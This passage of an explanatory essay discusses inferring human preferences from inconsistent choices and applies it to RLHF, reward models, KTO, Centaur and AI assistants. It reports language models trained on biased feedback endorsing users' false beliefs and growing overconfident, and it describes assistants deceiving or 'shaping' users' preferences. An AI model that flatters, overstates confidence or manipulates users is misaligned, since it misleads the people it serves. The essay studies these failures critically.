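Even with more data, the designer might not know which pension figure to trust. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a similar puzzle about coffee mugs. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked whether they would sell it, while students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups were choosing whether to go home with a mug or with cash. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

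### A donut, a promise and a house

Perfect prediction wouldn't settle the matter either. Consider three people whose behaviour a machine can predict exactly:

- Alice sets off for the vegetarian cafe, eats a donut on the way and regrets it that evening.
- Ana has promised Ben that she will help finish their presentation. A friend offers her a concert ticket, but she stays and works, wishing she were at the concert.
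- Tomas sells the family house a month after his wife's death because he can't bear to be in it. A year later he wishes he had kept it.

If the machine always takes later regret to show a mistake, it will count Tomas's sale as one. But a year later he may have forgotten how unbearable the house was, since calm people tend to underestimate strong feelings. If the machine ignores choices made in grief, it may ignore one that Tomas had good reason to make. If it counts only what people enjoy, it will treat Ana's promise as an error.

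The formulas treat temptation and obligation the same way. Subtracting temptation turned the smoker's apparent preference for smoking into one for abstaining, and subtracting obligation turned Ana's apparent preference for staying late into one for a free evening. A machine that subtracted both would help Ana get out of her promise. Most of us would subtract the temptation and keep the obligation, but that is a judgement about what matters to people.

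### Choices at face value, and choices with the errors removed

The standard view in microeconomics is that whatever a person chooses is best for them. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that this view, called revealed preference theory, requires choices to be consistent. If someone takes fruit when they could have had cake, they mustn't take cake on another occasion when they could have had fruit. Under this theory, Alice wanted the donut, Ana wanted to keep her promise and Tomas wanted to sell.

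Deferring to Alice is attractive because nobody else gets to decide what is good for her. Thoma (2021) notes in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that one can defend such deference without thinking that people always know best, because it also shows respect for their autonomy. But people aren't consistent. In an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. If Joe takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, the manager can't work out from his choices how to arrange the food.

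Thaler and Sunstein's answer is to ask what Joe would choose if he had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Many behavioural economists take this "laundered" view, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. It seems to let the manager help Joe by his own standards instead of hers.

Han Bleichrodt and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions, removes probability distortion and loss aversion from the fitted model, and chooses the treatment the corrected model recommends. An adviser using this method would choose the gamble for the person who took a certain $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130, because the gamble is worth slightly more to that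 person when the probabilities are undistorted.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. If that were right, removing the shell would reveal consistent preferences, but they see no reason to expect this.

To show why, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. That knowledge may still not determine which is better, because there is no known rule for weighing pleasure against health. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is in front. If his reasons don't settle the question, following that feeling isn't a mistake, so even his choices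 may depend on the layout of the counter.

Infante and colleagues make a similar objection to Bleichrodt's method. Someone who has just heard that the chance is 80 per cent will say it is 80 per cent if asked. They choose *as if* they believed something else, but it doesn't follow that a false belief caused the choice. A doctor who has to decide may still need to adjust the patient's answers to fit a model. Infante and colleagues accept this as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

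They accept that people make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made one. But the tariffs have an objective order, from cheap to expensive, and there is no such order for cake and fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't single out a person's true reward function. Infante and colleagues' argument goes further because, if they are right, a person sometimes has no true reward function.

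### Regret, consistency and underlying desires

Hausman replied that we can often tell what Joe really prefers without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health evidently matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy the cake, he might have regretted that while he was there. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

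This seems right about regret taken alone, but less convincing when someone regrets the same thing in many settings, including while doing it, as some smokers do.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to defend purification by redefining "rational" to mean that a person's attitudes are consistent, rather than that they come from a special reasoning process. Joe's purified preferences are those of a consistent Joe who differs as little as possible from the real one. If he intends to stay healthy, believes that this means eating fruit and still intends to eat cake, the smallest change that makes him consistent may be to change his intention to eat cake. But weakening his intention to stay healthy would also make him consistent, and it isn't obvious which change is smaller.

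Thoma agrees with much of the critique. If purified preferences are supposed to already exist in Joe's mind, then he acts against his own better judgement whenever the counter influences his choice, which is implausible. If they are only what he would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with him. For example, someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but that wouldn't justify taking books away from someone who knows little.

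She therefore judges choices by the desires behind them, such as wanting food that is tasty, healthy and cheap. People can be mistaken about which choice would satisfy those desires. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. Telling her what is in it helps her satisfy a desire she already has.

Where no such mistake is evident, Thoma defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It first discards choices that clearly rest on a mistake, then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe switches between cake and fruit but never takes liquorice when he could have either, cake and fruit both rank above liquorice, and neither ranks above the other. The method avoids inventing a preference, but it also can't rank the options for Alice, who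 prefers the cafe from a distance and the donut close up.

### Plans that settle what someone wants

DesRoches thinks Joe's plans can reveal preferences that his separate choices leave unclear. Suppose Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he feels positively about it, believes he has good reasons to value it, and treats it as a fixed point when deciding what to do. If he adopts a plan for eating healthily, the choices that fit the plan express what DesRoches calls his values-based preferences. The commitment is an actual state of mind that lasts from one situation to the next, so this account doesn't depend on what an idealised version of Joe would prefer.

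Joe still has to get past the cake. DesRoches compares three strategies:

- A myopic Joe plans to eat fruit, sees the cake and eats it.
- A sophisticated Joe knows this will happen, so he drinks a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving. He eats the fruit but feels uncomfortable.
- A resolute Joe decides to eat fruit and does so, although the cake looks better when he gets there.

Resolute Joe does best because he gets the fruit without the discomfort. But the comparison assumes that he can be resolute, and DesRoches sets aside the debate about when this is possible. A machine that assumes Alice is resolute will let her walk past the donut store.

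The case for following the plan is easier to see over many meals. Suppose Joe has lunch on 100 days, and each day he wants cake that day and fruit on all the others. If he follows his wish each time, he eats cake 100 times. Yet even with cake in front of him, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. Acting on his momentary wishes therefore leads to a result that he dislikes at every moment.

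Joe can commit to eating fruit and still include some cake in his plan, or he can reconsider and give up the commitment. He can also make an exception when a wish is strong enough. Under a test that DesRoches adapts from the philosopher David Gauthier, a wish is strong enough if Joe would act on it even if that meant acting on every wish of the same strength. He might refuse cake on an ordinary Tuesday, because accepting it would mean eating cake most days, but he might happily accept cake at every wedding.

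Infante and colleagues had already described a version of Joe who values both spontaneity and health and has to decide each time which to favour. He can use the test to decide, but his answer could still depend on how hungry he is. DesRoches also accepts that the account covers only people who have the relevant commitment.

This reasoning fits Alice if she is committed to eating well. It would also support Ana's choice if she values being someone who keeps her word, whether or not she enjoys the evening. It is less helpful in Tomas's case. If he and his wife had planned to grow old in the house, her death removed the reason for the plan, and he may not have formed a new one yet.

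### When there is no ranking to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are basic. In their view, people construct them from reasons and values when they need to choose. If Joe picks fruit over cake and we infer only that he prefers fruit, we don't know whether he cares about health or price, so we can't predict what he will do when the cake is cheaper.

One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates each option separately by each value that matters, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good.

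Being unable to compare two options is different from valuing them equally. If someone chooses each country half the time, the Boltzmann model infers that the two are worth the same to them. With β = 1, it then predicts that an improvement worth 2 to either country would raise that country's share to 88 per cent. But a person who can't compare freedom with security may still choose each country about half the time after the improvement. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that the machine will treat someone forced to choose between incomparable options as irrational, because they may reverse their choice when the same options come up again.

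As one remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. If fruit is worth between 3 and 6 to Joe and cake between 4 and 5, the machine shouldn't rank them. If liquorice is worth between 0 and 1, it can safely leave the liquorice out.

They also point out that an ordinary reward function can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise. Such a function depends only on the present state and action, but Ana's reason to stay depends on what she told Ben last week. The modeller has to include the promise in the state or use a representation that keeps track of history.

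Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as such. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, so it might tell Ana about the concert but wouldn't invent an excuse for her to give Ben. They still see a use for learned reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

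The earlier dispute still partly applies here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour human models that link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. This resembles the laundered view, and SuperReasoner is a problem for it too, although their model allows a thoughtful person's ranking to be incomplete.

Later work has developed the proposal in different ways. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override preferences for purposes such as supporting people's relationships and institutions. It therefore matters who sets those standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, so a system that satisfies people's current preferences may have helped to form them.

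### When to ask, and when to defer

Suppose an assistant orders Joe's lunch and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he would rather have fruit than cake. Ordering the wrong thing is a loss of 3 for Joe if he wanted fruit and 4 if he wanted cake, and the annoyance of being asked is a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from ordering cake and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from ordering fruit, so the assistant should ask. Asking remains best as long as the probability that he wants fruit is between about 17 and 88 per cent.

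An assistant can do this only if it tracks its uncertainty about what people want. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine will remain under the supervision of imperfectly rational people only if it explicitly models that uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that Joe has an answer and that it doesn't depend on when the assistant asks. The assistant could ask him before lunch and again at the counter. It could also use Gauthier's test and ask whether he wants to have cake whenever he feels like this, which is more informative than asking whether he wants cake now. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* proposes relying on "confirmed choices", which people say they would want themselves to repeat. Alice would probably not confirm the donut, while Ana might well confirm keeping her promise. Tomas's case is harder because he will only sell that house once.

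If Joe gives different answers at different times and neither rests on a mistake, the assistant has no better ranking to replace his choice with and should usually defer to it. Deferring also makes sense when little is at stake. Thoma thinks the burden of proof for overriding a choice should be high, and it is hard to get evidence that one of two conflicting choices is the mistake without talking to the person.

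*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) adds the condition that a choice should be treated as showing what is good for someone only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. The assistant could therefore tell Joe that people tend to take whatever is in front, then let him choose. Knowledge isn't always enough, since Alice may know that the smell of donuts will tempt her and still give in.

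### Helping people bind themselves

Alice may want a different kind of help, such as an offer from the assistant to plan a route that avoids the donut store or to order her meal before she leaves. Unlike a correction, an offer lets her decide which of her conflicting wishes to act on.

The offer still favours what Alice wants when she is far from the donuts, so she should choose the restriction herself and know how to undo it. A short delay before it lifts would keep her from acting on a passing impulse but still let her change course if circumstances change. Being able to undo a choice matters most when people can't foresee how they will feel, as with the women who declined anaesthesia before labour. In Tomas's case, the assistant might suggest renting the house out for a year, so that he could leave immediately without having to decide in the worst month of his life whether to give it up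 for good.

### How correction becomes paternalism

Some influence is unavoidable, because the cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter and an assistant has to list options in some order. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the manager should arrange the food to make customers better off, but choosing an order is different from claiming to know what Joe truly prefers.

Infante and colleagues compare such claims with the case of a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent overrides a real wish because she thinks she knows better, and she doesn't pretend that the child is mistaken about wanting it. An assistant that describes Joe's wish for cake as an error may also be overriding a real wish on its own judgment, while appearing only to carry out his instructions.

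Thoma's distinction between ends and means helps to decide which departures to correct. Telling the vegetarian that the mince pie contains no meat corrects her belief about how to get what she wants. Hiding the cake on the grounds that Joe ought to care more about health replaces one of his ends. The second kind of correction may rest on what *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) calls an objective list theory, which holds that goods such as health make a life better whether or not the person wants them. A designer may hold such a theory, but shouldn't present its conclusions about what is good for Joe as Joe's preferences.

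Even when an assistant corrects only how a person pursues their goals, it can go too far by working around their judgement. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman and Welch contrast rational persuasion with "shaping", which exploits flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. Giving Alice a reason to keep walking leaves the decision to her, but falsely telling her that the donut store is closed bypasses her judgement.

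Approval after the fact is a weak safeguard. If an assistant puts fruit in front of Joe for a year, he may come to prefer it and approve every choice. He might have approved cake just as readily if the assistant had put that in front of him instead. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want. The assistant should therefore ask Joe before it starts rearranging his lunches, so that he can refuse based on preferences it hasn't yet changed.

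## Applying human models to language model feedback and assistants

An assistant that orders Joe's lunch would probably run on a language model, and its developers would already have trained that model on many other people's choices. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these picks. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing its writing too much.

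The standard rule linking scores to picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, which gives A a probability of exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(A) produces the rule above. RLHF is therefore a form of preference inference, and any consistent influence on annotators' choices ends up in the scores.

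Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer corrects the mistake and another goes along with it. Annotators value the correction 1 point more, but they also feel a pull of 1.5 points towards agreeing with the user. They therefore pick the agreeable answer 62 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 points higher. As with the smoker, collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

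### Agreement

Training can turn a slight bias in the scores into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens. ("Sycophancy" here means endorsing a user's false belief.) If all agreeable answers have one score and all corrections another, then ideal training changes the odds of agreeing as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(s × difference in score)

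where s is the strength of the training. If the original model agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time and the difference is 0.5, it will agree 76 per cent of the time at s = 4 and 98 per cent at s = 10. The annotators preferred agreement only 62 per cent of the time.

The direction of the change depends on how strongly annotators feel as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer the agreeable answer in each of nine pairs, but in a tenth pair the agreeable answer is so bad that only 1 per cent prefer it. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. The reward model will therefore favour corrections on average, although most annotators preferred the agreeable answer in nine of the ten pairs.

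Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions, each with a user's mistaken suggestion added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers increased agreement with the mistake on these questions and reduced it on the others.

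This is indirect evidence about annotators, because a reward model can also go wrong for other reasons. But Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which Sharma and colleagues found that annotators tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

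### Length and confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with length. Reward models commonly learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language models trained on those scores become wordy. The higher scores may partly reflect a reasonable preference, since longer answers can contain more useful information.

Developers often respond by penalising long answers. When Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small language model, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging.

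Answer length is also related to agreement with the user. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage agreement, although the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs.

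They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, so developers have to look at what the retrained model writes and measure several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

An annotator's state may also affect their labels, as hunger affected the office workers' choice of snacks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit to detect labels that shift with the annotator's state.

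### A rationality parameter for each comparison

No positive β reversed the inferred preference for smoking, and a reward model that uses one β for every comparison has the same limitation. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues give each comparison its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability that the annotator's pick reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40.

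| D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The reward model multiplies the difference in scores by β. If two answers start with equal scores, a comparison with D = 0.6 has about 1/400 as much influence as one with D = 0.2.

A language model judge estimates D from both the question and the annotator's answer. In a well-known problem, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who avoids this mistake gets a high β, even though the question leads most people to make it.

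The researchers tested the method on a dataset covering 29 biases, with one biased and one unbiased answer to each question. They simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on their preferences, and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model then chose the unbiased answer on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

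| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Fixed β | Separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each unbiased one and β = 1, the biased answer scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. Training then pushes the language model to choose it almost every time. With separate values of β, one unbiased label can outweigh all three biased ones. A second language model also improved with this method, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. On a smaller dataset with only 21 test questions, the method did much better than a fixed β, but its advantage over the untrained model could have been due to chance.

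### What down-weighting can repair

The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the method gained over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point on the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time. Much of the information about which answer is better therefore comes from the judge rather than the annotators.

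The method also requires the judge to treat annotators who make the mistake differently from those who avoid it. If every comparison on a question had the same low β, the reward model would still infer a preference for the biased answer, and in theory a stronger one, since halving β doubles the inferred difference. In a test on the smaller dataset, a version based only on how misleading the question was got 9.4 per cent right, about the same as with a fixed β. If every annotator makes the same mistake, there are no correct labels to give more weight to.

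The researchers simulated all the biased labels and used questions with answers they could treat as correct. Joe's choice between cake and fruit has no such answer, so a judge that labelled it biased might be replacing his preference with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational.

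### Building prospect theory into training

*KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses prospect theory for a different purpose. It trains a language model directly on answers that people have marked as good or bad, without a reward model. For each answer, it calculates

r = ln (probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

and compares r with a reference point z, which is roughly the average of r over the new model's own answers. The value of an answer is then

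- good answer: w₁ × L(b(r − z))
- bad answer: w₂ × L(b(z − r))

where L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training raises these values by making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The number b controls how quickly the value levels off and has nothing to do with annotators' rationality. With b = 0.1 and w₁ = 1, raising r for a good answer from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to its value, while the next 10 add only 0.15.

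KTO uses the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses from prospect theory. It leaves out the weighting of probabilities, because people don't see how likely a model was to give each possible answer. It replaces the theory's original value function because that function made training unstable.

KTO also leaves out loss aversion by default. Tversky and Kahneman found that the median person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO sets w₁ and w₂ to 1. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, its developers generally got the best results by weighting good examples 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as bad ones. They suggest giving bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic answers.

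The method matched or outperformed DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison it raised accuracy on maths problems from 40.0 to 53.5 per cent. This makes it useful for training, but better maths scores aren't evidence that it has captured what annotators want.

Matching people's loss aversion is also different from correcting for it. Suppose a revised answer is clearer, which is worth 2 to an annotator, but omits a detail worth 1. If the annotator weights losses by 2.25, the revision feels like 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, and they mark it as bad. A machine that corrects for loss aversion would infer the underlying gain of 1 and make more revisions like it. One that matches it would also weight losses by 2.25 and avoid such revisions. KTO's default version does neither, because it treats the annotator's mark as accurate.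 Which approach is right depends on whether the annotator is overreacting or really minds losing the detail that much, which can't be determined from the mark alone.

KTO offers some protection against random mistakes. It largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, which may be mislabelled. When annotators disagree about two answers, it also favours the one the majority prefers. Neither feature helps when most annotators make the same mistake.

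### Do language models already understand how people choose?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so they might already contain a better human model than any researcher could write down. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025; first released in 2024) tested this by asking five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

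Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed unaffected by the probabilities. The best predictions, from GPT-4 Turbo with reasoning, had a correlation of only 0.64 with what people chose.

In a second task, the models were given the set of objects a person had chosen and inferred what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Liu and colleagues explain that people also assume others are more rational than they really are. A language model can therefore agree with human judges, as Evans and colleagues' model of Alice and Beth did, and still be wrong about how people choose.

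Training a language model on human choices helps it predict new ones. In *Centaur* (2024, final version 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, gave the choices of new participants a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models, which included prospect theory. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with a new cover story or an extra option, and in experiments on logical reasoning, which its training data did not include.

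Later work suggests that this doesn't require such a large model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compared Centaur with smaller models trained in a similar way, using *Psych-201*, a collection that includes experiments outside Centaur's training data. On a loss-aversion task, a 14-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.50, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.69 for guessing. On one planning task, a 4-billion-parameter model did much better than Centaur, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.46. Centaur also has trouble outside psychology experiments. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), it often failed to follow the instructions for some of the questions.

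Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with no special training on a planning task could come close to Centaur's results when given a description of how the task worked. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

General-purpose models have improved too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports progress in predicting human behaviour, so Liu and colleagues' figures probably understate what current models can do. Other recent studies examine the choices models make themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models choose between gambles almost rationally. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger, more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave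 rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Neither result shows how well these models predict people, since a model that chooses rationally could still accurately predict people's irrational choices.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't show what people want, as the smoker's case illustrates. But a model like Centaur could help test human models, for example by simulating how people would behave in situations that a simpler model wasn't fitted to.

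### Commitment in assistants

An assistant that works on a task for hours has to decide which of a person's remarks to act on. "Lisbon might be nice in May" and "book Lisbon for the 12th of May" both show where the person is thinking of going, but only the second expresses a commitment. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design, and found that almost none made this distinction. The systems generally acted on whatever the user told them.

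The review draws on Bratman's view that an intention is more than a strong desire. An assistant may weigh a desire against other considerations or set it aside, but the user expects it to carry out an intention. Ram and colleagues point out that how committed a user is to a request is separate from how sure the assistant is about what the user means. They suggest that the assistant offer a preview when the meaning is clear but the user is undecided, and act when the user is firmly committed. If the user is committed but the assistant isn't sure what they mean, it makes sense to ask first.

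An instruction can also leave details open for different reasons. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lisbon may be happy with any reasonable one, may have a particular area in mind, or may not have decided what they want. The assistant should choose a hotel in the first case, ask which area in the second, and show some options in the third. Those options can shape the preference the assistant is trying to learn. Ram and colleagues warn that users may come to think that an assistant's idea was their own, and recommend keeping a record of who proposed what.

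The researchers judged each system from its published description and left out those used mainly for monitoring or operational control, so their findings may not apply to every commercial assistant. But the problem grows with the length of the task, because plans change along the way. If the Lisbon trip is for a conference and the organisers cancel the conference, an assistant that recorded only "book a hotel" would still book one. If it had also recorded why the user was travelling, it would have reason to check whether the hotel was still needed.

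OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Russell treats instructions as one kind of behaviour among many, so the Spec gives them more weight than he does. The Spec's approach is a sensible starting point, because people usually give instructions deliberately, whereas a click may be an accident or a passing impulse. But the word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, such as Russell's example of the request for coffee.

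Instructions can also conflict. Suppose the smoker tells an assistant on Monday not to order cigarettes, then asks for a packet on Friday night. Both instructions are clear, but the second could reflect a change of mind or a moment of temptation. Responding is easier if the assistant asked on Monday how firm the decision was and how the smoker would want to reverse it. If they agreed on a one-hour delay, the assistant can wait an hour on Friday and then order the cigarettes if the smoker still wants them.
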